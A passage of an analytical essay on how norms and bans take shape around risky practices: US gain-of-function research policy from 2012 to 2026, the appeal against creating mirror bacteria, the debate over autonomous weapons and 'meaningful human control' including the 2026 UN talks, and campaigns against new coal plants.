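In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of work on H5N1 for 60 days, but the halt lasted about a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes it as a way to give the scientific community time. The researchers could agree on what to stop because they had two particular experiments in mind, and few laboratories were doing anything similar. Those who ran the experiments had also announced the work themselves, so nobody had to discover who was responsible.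 It was much harder to write a rule that covered the next such experiment, on a different virus, without also covering ordinary virology.

### Turning two experiments into a category

US officials have tried at least six definitions since then.

| Rule | Which organisms | Which changes | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 policy | 15 listed agents and toxins | More lethal, more transmissible or otherwise more harmful | Review |
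| October 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More disease or easier spread in mammals through the respiratory tract | No new funding |
| December 2017 rules | Pathogens likely to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent | Greater transmissibility or virulence | Review before funding |
| May 2024 policy, strictest category | Pathogens likely to spread widely and cause at least moderate disease | Greater pandemic potential | Review before funding |
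| May 2025 order | Any disease-causing agent or toxin | Any of seven outcomes, with "significant societal consequences" | Suspension |
| July 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | The same seven, more broadly worded | Ban on federal funding |

The 2012 policy allowed officials to demand safeguards, classify the research or end its funding (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The following February the government added further requirements for funding, which Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, call a direct response to the bird flu controversy. The 2012 policy's main advantage was that it relied on a list of agents, since a laboratory knows whether it is working with H5N1 or anthrax. But a list covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, and this one contained no coronaviruses.

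The 2014 pause did include two coronaviruses. The Obama administration announced it after accidents at federal laboratories, and it applied to projects that officials could reasonably expect to make the three kinds of virus covered more dangerous in mammals. The phrase "in mammals" was broad enough to include attempts to adapt MERS to mice, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, soon exempted some of that work.

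The 2017 rules replaced the pause with case-by-case review. They did not cover routine surveillance and vaccine production, so that officials would not have to stop obviously useful work and then exempt it. Klotz and Koblentz, two specialists in biological weapons, found the principles reasonable but thought the government could strengthen the review process.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023), which advises the US government, later warned that the emphasis on pathogens that are both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could lead reviewers to miss some pandemic risks. A virus that kills one in 200 of the people it infects is far less virulent than Ebola, so a reviewer might reasonably decide that it isn't "highly" virulent. But if it infected half the world's population, about four billion people, it would kill 20 million.

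The 2024 policy lowered that threshold. It also replaced the phrase "gain of function" with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" because the old term was somewhat vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The officials' problem with the phrase was that laboratories could not tell from it what to do, whereas geneticists had dropped "eugenics" partly to escape its stigma.

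Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, gave the new policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, New York Times, 2024). He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects. The rules were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

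Universities prepared to comply with the policy by 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His order brought back the term "gain-of-function research" and added the word "dangerous" before it.

### How COVID-19 made the dispute partisan

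The COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, where the Institute of Virology had studied bat coronaviruses with some American funding. Science noted that the US-funded experiments that worried officials involved bat viruses only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. Nobody has established whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or in nature. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* reports that the US National Intelligence Council leans towards a natural origin, with low confidence. The FBI and the CIA have leaned towards a laboratory origin. After the pandemic the Wuhan institute refused to cooperate with its American research partner, so investigators could not retrieve records that might have helped.

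The older debate about laboratory safety became sharper as politicians took up the question, according to Zimmer and Mueller. Much of the argument in Congress depended on the definition of gain-of-function research. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, accused Anthony Fauci, then the government's leading infectious disease official, of having funded such research in Wuhan. Fauci denied it. NIH maintained that the Wuhan experiments fell outside the category its rules covered. In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, NIH's second-in-command, told a House subcommittee that the agency had funded gain-of-function research there in the generic sense of the phrase, but not in the regulated sense. To people who thought the phrase meant making pandemic viruses, the first part of his answer sounded like an admission that NIH had funded that work.

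Some of those involved did lose standing, which is the test of a stigma. EcoHealth Alliance, an American group, had passed NIH money to the Wuhan institute. In January 2025 the US health department barred it from federal funding for five years, officially for failures of reporting and oversight rather than for the experiments themselves.

Trump's order made the issue more partisan. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accuses the Biden administration of recklessness and says that COVID-19 "revealed the risk of such practices". That wording implies a laboratory origin without quite claiming one. The trade press responded in similarly partisan terms, with Fierce Biotech publishing *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*. Because intelligence agencies disagree about the origin, both the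 word "unsupported" and the order's implication seem too confident.

Both parties, however, have had concerns about the research. The Biden administration issued its 2024 rules partly in response to the pandemic and the Wuhan studies. Lipsitch cautiously supported Trump's order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. A new pandemic would be bad enough to justify stricter rules even if COVID-19 came from an animal market. But the dispute over its origin gave people a reason to judge the rules by who had proposed them.

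The suspicion also reached research that had nothing to do with enhancing viruses. Jay Bhattacharya, whom Trump put in charge of NIH, supports the laboratory-leak theory and wanted tighter control of foreign collaborations so that "a Wuhan situation never happens again". The Economist found that NIH awarded 38 percent fewer grants with foreign components in 2025 and 2026 than in the three years before. One suspended project was an Italian engineer's work on a tiny plate for delivering drugs into arthritic joints. Budget cuts and demands for accountability also contributed, so stigma can't explain the whole decline.

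### From suspension to ban

The 2025 order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that could have "significant societal consequences" and that would "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes. In plain terms, these are:

- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
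- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a population more susceptible to it
- bringing back an extinct or eradicated agent

In June 2025 NIH said it would end support for foreign projects that met the definition if they were in countries of concern or had inadequate oversight. It would suspend the other projects that met the definition, and it would not consider requests for exceptions. The replacement policy was due within 120 days of the order, by early September. Reason (2025) reported later that month that the policy had not appeared and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virology.

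The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. It is dated 20 July, but officials released it on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which now includes work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes. Research therefore meets the definition if a scientist aims for a dangerous result, produces one by accident, or takes a substantial risk of producing one. Intent is not required, whereas under chemical weapons law an owner's purpose can decide whether a cylinder of chlorine is legal.

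A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of these outcomes. Under the policy, the outcome must be more than a remote possibility, and experts should generally expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". An independent body must review each such project to make sure it won't turn into the prohibited kind of research, and recommend whether to fund it.

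The policy is worded like a taboo. Under it, some research should not happen "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". But a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the harm against any contribution to medical countermeasures, a calculation that a taboo is supposed to rule out. If officials follow the footnote, they will still judge each experiment individually before deciding whether it is forbidden.

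The ban is also narrower than the word "stopping" in its title might suggest. It governs federal money and the institutions that receive it. The government only encourages companies without federal funding to adopt similar controls, though failing to do so could affect their chances of getting federal money later. Researchers may still design a more dangerous organism on a computer, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. A grant proposal to make that organism would come under the ban or the review.

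On 28 July 2026, NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency issued detailed instructions. The instructions were due in mid-November, but on 24 November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still showed them as awaited. So some researchers have spent well over a year waiting to learn whether their work is forbidden.

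### Complaints from both directions

Virologists object that the label harms research people need. The ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, said in a statement that stopping research in the policy's broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that he would rather see investment in facilities and training to make the research safe. Infectious disease specialists similarly warned in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026) that the country could be less prepared for the next outbreak.

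Research on drug resistance shows why they worry. A company developing an antiviral needs to know whether the virus could evolve to resist it, and one way to find out is to expose the virus to the drug and see whether resistance emerges. But resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. If the virus is mild and other drugs still work against it, the experiment probably won't have "significant negative societal consequences", so it can go ahead. The same experiment on a pandemic flu strain might be both more useful and more dangerous.

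The policy's definition of those consequences doesn't settle many such cases. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and losses of trade in an important farm commodity. Smaller effects on farming, energy and tourism can also be counted together. The definition of a biological agent is just as broad and covers microbes that damage equipment or spoil food. Separating routine research from dangerous research therefore depends almost entirely on judging how bad the consequences might be.

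Critics of risky research complain about vague wording too, but they fear it will let experiments through. The scientist who wants to do an experiment is usually the first to decide whether the rules cover it. Scientists must attest to their answer in writing, and each year reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have classified as not covered. A scientist who answers falsely can lose federal funding for up to five years. These measures may deter lying, but they will do less about a scientist who honestly thinks the risk is small. Cautious scientists may also give up useful projects to avoid the paperwork.

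Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could implement the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

Wain-Hobson (2026) argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the policy's flexible wording is a strength, because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do. He is confident that the policy rules out experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka, as well as reviving the 1918 flu virus. He challenges virologists to name one case in which dangerous gain-of-function research, rather than the ordinary kind, helped produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

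The challenge is fair because defenders often cite the benefits of the whole field to justify its riskiest experiments. W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, for example, defended research into how genetic changes make microbes more or less virulent as essential for detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. Knowledge about less virulent microbes doesn't justify making more virulent ones. But the challenge is hard to meet if people classify any experiment that proved useful and safe as ordinary. Some of the claimed benefits, such as knowing which mutations to watch for in wild birds, also would not take the form of a product.

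*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for deciding which research counts as dangerous. Clearer criteria would probably make those decisions more consistent, but they could not remove the disagreement about how much pandemic risk a given piece of knowledge is worth.

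### Mirror life, a line around something nobody has made

Biologists have had less trouble saying what they want to prevent with mirror life. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would reverse both.

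In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had worked towards creating mirror organisms, published an appeal in the journal *Science* against making them. Immune systems recognise and break down microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so many immune defences might not work against a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might not control it either. The scientists thought it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that engineered safety features would not make it safe enough. They asked that nobody build one unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary, and that funders refuse to support the attempt.

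The appeal covers a type of organism, whereas gain-of-function rules depend on how dangerous an organism might become. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to estimate how much worse a mirror bacterium would be than an ordinary one, or ask why somebody wants it. The scientists also exempted mirror-image molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. They expected a mirror bacterium to be at least a decade away, so no laboratory, company or patient depended on one.

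That last point makes agreement easier to reach but less impressive. The governments that banned gas shells in 1899 gave up a weapon that nobody had developed, and they broke the ban once they had the weapon. Nobody has yet had to honour the mirror-life appeal when the organism was within reach and a rival was close to making it.

Scientists continued the discussion at meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. The July 2026 policy then put a version of the appeal into US funding rules, in a six-word footnote. It counts creating mirror organisms as a way of "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent". Mirror bacteria don't fit that description well, because they would not be more harmful versions of existing germs, which may be why the drafters needed a footnote. Wain-Hobson welcomed it as close to what many of the signatories had wanted.

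The ban on creating a mirror organism doesn't settle how far researchers may go towards one. They would probably build it by making larger and more complicated mirror-image parts, many of which would have legitimate uses. The policy covers research with agents that can cause harm, and a single mirror-image protein may not count as such an agent. The policy also requires review of research that could lead to a forbidden outcome, but it doesn't specify at which step that review should begin.

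## Autonomous weapons: a campaign without a clear threshold

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. A coalition of campaign groups launched Stop Killer Robots in 2013, hoping to act early, as scientists did when they appealed against mirror bacteria before anyone had made one. By 2013, however, some warships had carried guns with this ability for more than thirty years. The campaign therefore has to explain how the weapons it wants to ban differ from those already in service, which is difficult because autonomy comes in degrees.

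### How a weapon can be more or less autonomous

The controversy over autonomous weapons concerns what the Red Cross calls critical functions, which are selecting a target and attacking it. Few people object to a drone that can land itself. Even weapons that select and attack targets on their own differ in how long they operate without a person, how large an area they cover, what they attack and how closely someone supervises them.

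| Weapon | What it does without a person | For how long | Over what area | Against what | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Explodes under pressure | Years or decades | The spot where it lies | Whoever steps on it | None once someone has laid it |
| Phalanx, a ship's close-in defence gun | Detects, tracks and fires | While the crew leaves it in automatic mode | The waters and air close to the ship | Mainly incoming missiles and aircraft | The crew can stop it |
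| Harpy, a loitering munition | Searches for a target and dives into it | Hours | An area chosen before launch | Radar installations | None needed after launch |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Steers itself in the final approach | Seconds | The last stretch of the flight | Usually a target the pilot has picked | The pilot may lose contact before impact |

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it has a target and then crashes into it. None of these four weapons is the most autonomous in every column. The landmine operates longest without supervision, but it can't search for anything. The Harpy searches a wide area, but only for radar. The drone with terminal guidance operates unsupervised for the shortest time, but its target may be a person.

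Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, simplify this by looking only at supervision. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey with five levels of human control:

1. A person deliberates about a specific target before attacking it.
2. A person chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests.
3. A program selects the target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects the target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
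5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

In practice, level 3 can turn into level 4. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, and one flying three times as fast covers it in 17. An officer may need most of that time to read the screen and check that the object isn't an airliner. The rules may still require a person to approve every shot, but the officer has time only to look for an obvious reason to stop it.

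### Definitions and "meaningful human control"

Governments have an interest in defining autonomy so that their own weapons don't count as autonomous. For years the British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon can do this, so Britain could promise never to develop fully autonomous weapons while paying for research into the technology behind them. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the definition made it harder to reach international agreement, and recommended bringing it into line with other countries' definitions.

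Roboticists use "autonomous" much more loosely. According to Bode and Watts, an automated machine runs through a fixed sequence of actions, while an autonomous one acts on what its sensors detect, so even a simple robot vacuum cleaner can be autonomous. Arms companies take advantage of the ambiguity. A witness told the Lords committee that they play up the autonomy of their products in marketing and play it down before the United Nations. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a later submission to Parliament, Enemark says that terminology problems have often frustrated the UN talks.

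The British group Article 36 offered a way round this in 2013 by asking how much control people keep, instead of how autonomous the machine is. It proposed making "meaningful human control" over individual attacks a legal requirement. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* says the idea that weapons should stay under human control then gained ground "across the opinion spectrum".

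The phrase "meaningful human control" spread partly because Article 36 left its meaning open to create room for negotiation. Its supporters agree that a weapon with no human control is unacceptable, and that it isn't enough for someone to press "fire" whenever a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation. They disagree about how much more control is needed. Some want a person to deliberate about the target before every attack. At the other extreme is a Dutch approach, which Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise because it would let a weapon act without human restraint once someone has deployed it.

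A study by the campaign and another by researchers working with the Red Cross divide meaningful control into three kinds. Designers can limit what a weapon is able to attack, commanders can limit where and for how long they use it, and operators can supervise it and switch it off. Both studies say all three matter, but neither says how much of one can make up for a lack of another. A navy can therefore claim meaningful control because its gun fires only at fast objects close to the ship, even if the crew has almost no time to intervene.

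Bode and Watts propose a firmer minimum. The operator should understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's choice instead of trusting it, and to abort the attack. These conditions are stricter than requiring a power switch, but they too are matters of degree, since an operator can understand a system more or less well.

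### The standard set by air defence

Armed forces had been deciding how much human control was enough long before diplomats took up the question. Ingvild Bode has argued, with Hendrik Huelss and later with Tom Watts, that a norm can grow out of what armed forces routinely do, even if nobody states it. Her main evidence comes from air defence systems, which shoot down aircraft and missiles.

In the Second World War, gunners tracked enemy aircraft by hand, with some help from machines that corrected their aim. Faster aircraft and missiles left people less time to react. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with anti-ship missiles, and the US Navy developed the Phalanx gun partly in response. By 2017 the manufacturer had built more than 850 of them for over twenty countries, and at least 89 countries had air defence systems of some kind.

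Bode and Watts catalogued 28 of these systems, built from the 1970s onwards. As engineers automated more tasks, operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Bode and Watts describe the remaining job as minimal but impossibly complex. The operator has little to do until something appears on the radar, and then has seconds to spot a mistake by a system that may be hard to understand.

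Such mistakes have killed many people. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003 American Patriot missiles destroyed friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, and in 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner. People took part in the decisions to fire on the two airliners, so these were not attacks by fully autonomous weapons. But they suggest that a person can be formally in charge and still fail to catch an error. Each disaster was a discrete, shocking event, and the attackers faced condemnation for killing the passengers. This led to some changes in how crews operate the systems, but not to a broader rethinking of automation in air defence.

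According to Bode and Watts, the result is an unspoken norm that a very small role for the operator is acceptable. They infer this, because governments rarely give their views on the arrangement and much of the technical information comes from manufacturers' marketing. Navies may accept such weak supervision only because nothing slower would stop a missile, which wouldn't commit them to accepting it for attacks on people.

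The campaign made the same distinction in 2020. It said that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control because they operate within tight limits, target munitions and let a person override them. This was politically sensible, since few governments would give up their missile defences, but it made human supervision harder to use as the dividing line. If a few seconds to override the machine are enough for Phalanx, campaigners need another reason to reject an attack drone that gives its operator the same amount of time.

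Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, objects to treating autonomous weapons as a future problem, because existing weapons have already shaped how governments think about human control. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, asked the British government to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous functions are already in widespread use. Acknowledging this would make the debate more honest, but it might make a ban look less realistic.

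### Why the campaigns against lasers and landmines are poor models

The Stop Killer Robots campaign drew on two earlier successes, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers and the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, whom Bode and Watts cite, compared the three campaigns and concluded that the strategy used against lasers and landmines was poorly suited to autonomous weapons.

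Blinding lasers were easier to campaign against than autonomous weapons. Sweden and Switzerland began seeking a ban in 1986, and the Red Cross held four meetings of experts to persuade governments that blinding soldiers was inhumane. The weapon was new, but everyone could imagine going blind. In 1995, before armies had adopted the lasers, governments added a ban to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons.

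The ban was also narrow. Some governments wanted to outlaw deliberate blinding by any laser, but the United States insisted that the ban cover only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances, guide bombs and disable enemy sensors, even though these can blind people by accident. In effect, governments banned one purpose of a dual-use technology and gave up little that they wanted.

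Landmines were harder, because armies had used them for decades and considered them indispensable. Campaigners changed the argument by publishing data from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost legs. When the CCW agreed only to weak restrictions in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a treaty outside it. Their rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and they signed the treaty in Ottawa fourteen months after the process began.

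The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that the country gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. This suggests that the stigma influenced US policy even without a legal commitment. However, the stigma did not stop five European countries that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, from moving to leave the treaty in 2025. They wanted mines for their defence.

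Rosert and Sauer point out that a landmine is a kind of object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. The degree of autonomy can even change during a mission. Doctors can recognise a landmine injury, but an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a remotely piloted one. The name "killer robots" attracts attention, but it also makes people think of the *Terminator* films and lets opponents dismiss the subject as science fiction.

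Campaigners have also argued that machines can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers, or surrendering soldiers from those still fighting. This may well be true today, but better software could weaken the argument. Rosert and Sauer recommended relying more on the claim that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity. In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, similarly calls this a moral red line and "not something that you can fix with better technology".

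The dignity argument is more durable because it doesn't depend on the error rate, but it is less clear why the argument applies to autonomous weapons in particular. An artillery crew shelling a forest also kills people it hasn't seen or thought about as individuals. Defenders can reply that the crew at least decides to attack that place at that moment, while someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know where, when or whom it will strike. But this is again a difference of degree, since a commander who sends such a weapon to a small area for ten minutes knows roughly what it will do.

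### A first use that nobody could identify

The first killing by an autonomous weapon would be the obvious shocking event for a taboo to form around. That killing may already have happened in Libya in March 2020. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that forces allied with the Libyan government had hunted down retreating fighters with drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel described them as lethal autonomous weapons that could attack without a data connection to an operator.

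The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in that attack, or that one acting alone had killed anyone. The manufacturer later said that an operator has to approve an attack. Newspapers noticed the report only in the spring of 2021, more than a year after the fighting, and specialists soon argued over whether it described a first use. Investigators would have needed the drone's settings or its operators' testimony to settle this, because they couldn't tell from a wreck who or what had made the decision.

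In Ukraine, drones have become more autonomous in small, practical steps. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, but a drone that can steer itself for the last few seconds may still hit its target. The pilot has already chosen the target, so such a drone seems little different from an ordinary guided missile. Software might then help a drone find a target again after losing sight of it, and later choose between several vehicles. It would be hard to say which of these improvements produced the first autonomous weapon.

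*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that some Ukrainian loitering munitions strike without human approval in the final stage of an attack. If these reports are accurate, what campaigners feared has already happened, at least for part of an attack. Yet in November 2026 journalists still disagreed about whether autonomous weapons were in use. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes their growing deployment in Ukraine, Lebanon and elsewhere, while KPBS says people remain in control for now, though very remotely. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

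Politics probably contributed to the lack of a scandal. The Libyan targets were armed fighters, and many of the governments that might have condemned Ukraine were helping it resist an invasion. An autonomous attack on a school by an army that few countries supported might have caused a scandal.

The same wars suggest that people can be outraged by drones without caring much about autonomy. Ukrainian civilians have described drones hunting them as they shop, and the UN attributes 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year to drones. Journalists describe most of these weapons as remotely controlled or semi-autonomous. Public opinion may depend more on the deaths than on whether a pilot controlled the final strike.

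### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. They last adopted binding rules, on unexploded munitions, in 2003.

Campaigners could have left the CCW, as they did with landmines. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each moved elsewhere after one failure there. When the article was published, Stop Killer Robots had stayed for two of the forum's five-year cycles, partly because of the pandemic, and it has since stayed for a third. The drawback of leaving is that the countries with the most advanced weapons could ignore a treaty negotiated elsewhere.

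In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text sets out elements of a possible agreement but leaves open whether the rules would be binding. Anews describes the weapons under discussion as those that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. This description is much closer to the roboticists' idea of autonomy than to the old British one, so governments can no longer easily avoid the debate by insisting that a weapon is autonomous only if it understands its orders.

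The next month, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for negotiations on an "instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Support was already high in 2024, when the Assembly adopted an earlier resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3. An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so the 163 countries did not necessarily all want a treaty.

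Governments then came to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November, with very different plans. Seven countries from several regions wanted a draft of binding rules in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed finishing a draft by 2028, after thirty days of negotiations. The United States proposed spending five years discussing voluntary guidelines. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda.

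Negotiators at the UN reached a compromise that gives government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so they agreed on "develop" instead, Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. One campaigner called the deal a "nothing burger", and the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

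The lack of a clear threshold can't explain all of this. Most governments were willing to start negotiating without settling every detail, and the countries that resisted binding rules include some of the leading developers of the weapons. A sharper definition might even have hardened their opposition by showing exactly what they would have to give up. But the vagueness also helps them, because a government can say it supports human control and still reject every rule about how much control is required.

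Public opinion seems to favour the campaign. Løvold cites a survey in which 94 percent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, was behind the survey, and it is easy to support a treaty in general. A better sign of stigma would be a government or company losing allies or customers because it made autonomous weapons, but there is little evidence of that so far.

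### Two sets of rules instead of one line

One reply is that a law doesn't need to say where autonomy begins. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots makes a similar proposal, which would ban weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control. In much the same way, road law bans some vehicles and, without defining "fast", sets different speed limits for motorways and streets near schools.

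A two-tier agreement could treat each of the four weapons in the table differently. It would prohibit a new autonomous weapon that, like an anti-personnel mine, attacks whoever comes near. Phalanx could stay in service as long as a crew supervised it and it fired only at certain objects. Commanders could use a Harpy only for a limited time and over an area with few civilians. The rules for a drone with terminal guidance would depend on whether it could switch to a target the pilot had not chosen, and whether that target could be a person.

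Amoroso and Tamburrini support this kind of flexibility. They doubt that one standard of control can suit both a defence against incoming rockets and a weapon that searches for targets in a town, and think milder control may be enough for the rocket defence. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, likewise argues that governments can regulate autonomy, though with difficulty. The lack of a single threshold is therefore a smaller problem for lawyers than it first appears.

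A general ban on weapons that nobody can "meaningfully control" would revive the old dispute, but the ban on targeting people is more specific. It resembles the landmine treaty, which prohibits mines meant for people and allows those meant for vehicles. The two kinds of mine differ physically, since an anti-vehicle mine normally needs much more weight to set it off, but the difference between drones may be entirely in their software. An army could show inspectors a drone that attacks only tanks, then load a different set of targets before its next flight.

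The second tier would be even harder to defend with stigma. Suppose the rules let a weapon search an area for thirty minutes, and a commander lets it search for forty. A military lawyer could call that a violation, and a court might punish it if there were records. But if the weapon then destroyed an enemy radar and hurt no civilians, few people would probably be horrified by the extra ten minutes.

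## Coal and other fossil fuels: stigma against a continuous economic activity

People burn fossil fuels all day, in every country, because the energy is useful. A car journey of 25 kilometres releases about four kilograms of carbon dioxide, roughly one ten-trillionth of what the world emits in a year. The driver intends no harm, and nobody could trace any harm to that journey. Climate change results from an enormous number of such acts, so it is gradual and pervasive.

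Campaigners have responded by condemning things that look more like events, such as the building of a coal-fired power station, the government loan that pays for it, or the licence to drill for oil. They say less about emissions in general.

### Counting coal instead of carbon

The political theorist Fergus Green argues for norms that prohibit particular fossil fuel activities, such as opening a coal mine, because he thinks they will motivate people more than the emissions targets in UN treaties. He compares them to the norms against slavery, wars of aggression and nuclear testing, practices that governments once considered normal.

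Some of his reasons concern communication. Few people can picture two degrees of average warming, but "no new coal mines" is easy to understand. A mine or power station can also pollute the air and water of people who live nearby, whereas carbon dioxide warms the whole planet over decades. Farmers, doctors and church groups may join a campaign against a mine for this reason, even if they rarely think about the climate. The campaign can also win if the company cancels the project, and small victories keep people involved.

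Green's argument about blame matters most for stigma. As long as people see climate change as a side effect of billions of ordinary lives, they have nobody in particular to be angry with, whereas they can blame a mine on its owner. Bill McKibben, the American activist who started the campaign for investors to sell their fossil fuel shares, wrote in 2012 that "movements require enemies".

Green and Declan Kuch later extended the argument to how the world tracks progress, contrasting "counting carbon" with "counting coal". A country's emissions have to be estimated using many assumptions, whereas a new power station can be identified directly, along with its owner and opening date.

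Global Energy Monitor, a research group that supports the move to clean energy, records the owners, locations and status of coal-fired generating units of 30 megawatts or more in its *Global Coal Plant Tracker* (2026). Its researchers count a plant as under construction once builders pour concrete or start on the foundations, not after a ceremonial stone-laying, and they check satellite images where they can. They call a project shelved after two years without activity and cancelled after four, since companies often drop plans without telling anyone.

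The researchers also estimate each plant's carbon dioxide emissions, which takes more guesswork. They start from the plant's capacity and the average rate at which plants in that country run, then adjust for the type of coal and the efficiency of the technology. In China the average rate fell from 56 to 52 percent in 2025, so the estimate for a typical Chinese plant would have dropped by about 7 percent, even though the plant and its owner were the same. A count of plants is steadier, which helps in assigning blame, but it is only a proxy for the emissions that do the damage.

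### Three kinds of prohibition

The most established of these norms is against building new coal plants. In 2017 Britain and Canada launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose government members promise to close their existing coal power stations and build no new ones, unless the stations are fitted with carbon capture. At the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, 47 countries supported a separate statement against new "unabated" plants (those without carbon capture), although Indonesia accepted only part of it, according to Power Magazine's *Indonesia, Vietnam, Poland, S. Korea, Ukraine Commit to Phasing Out Coal Power*.

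Coal was the easiest fossil fuel to start with. Nazareth, Shawoo and colleagues (2022), in *The equity dimensions of anti-fossil fuel norms*, point out that it produces the most emissions per unit of energy, pollutes the local air, and increasingly costs more than renewable power.

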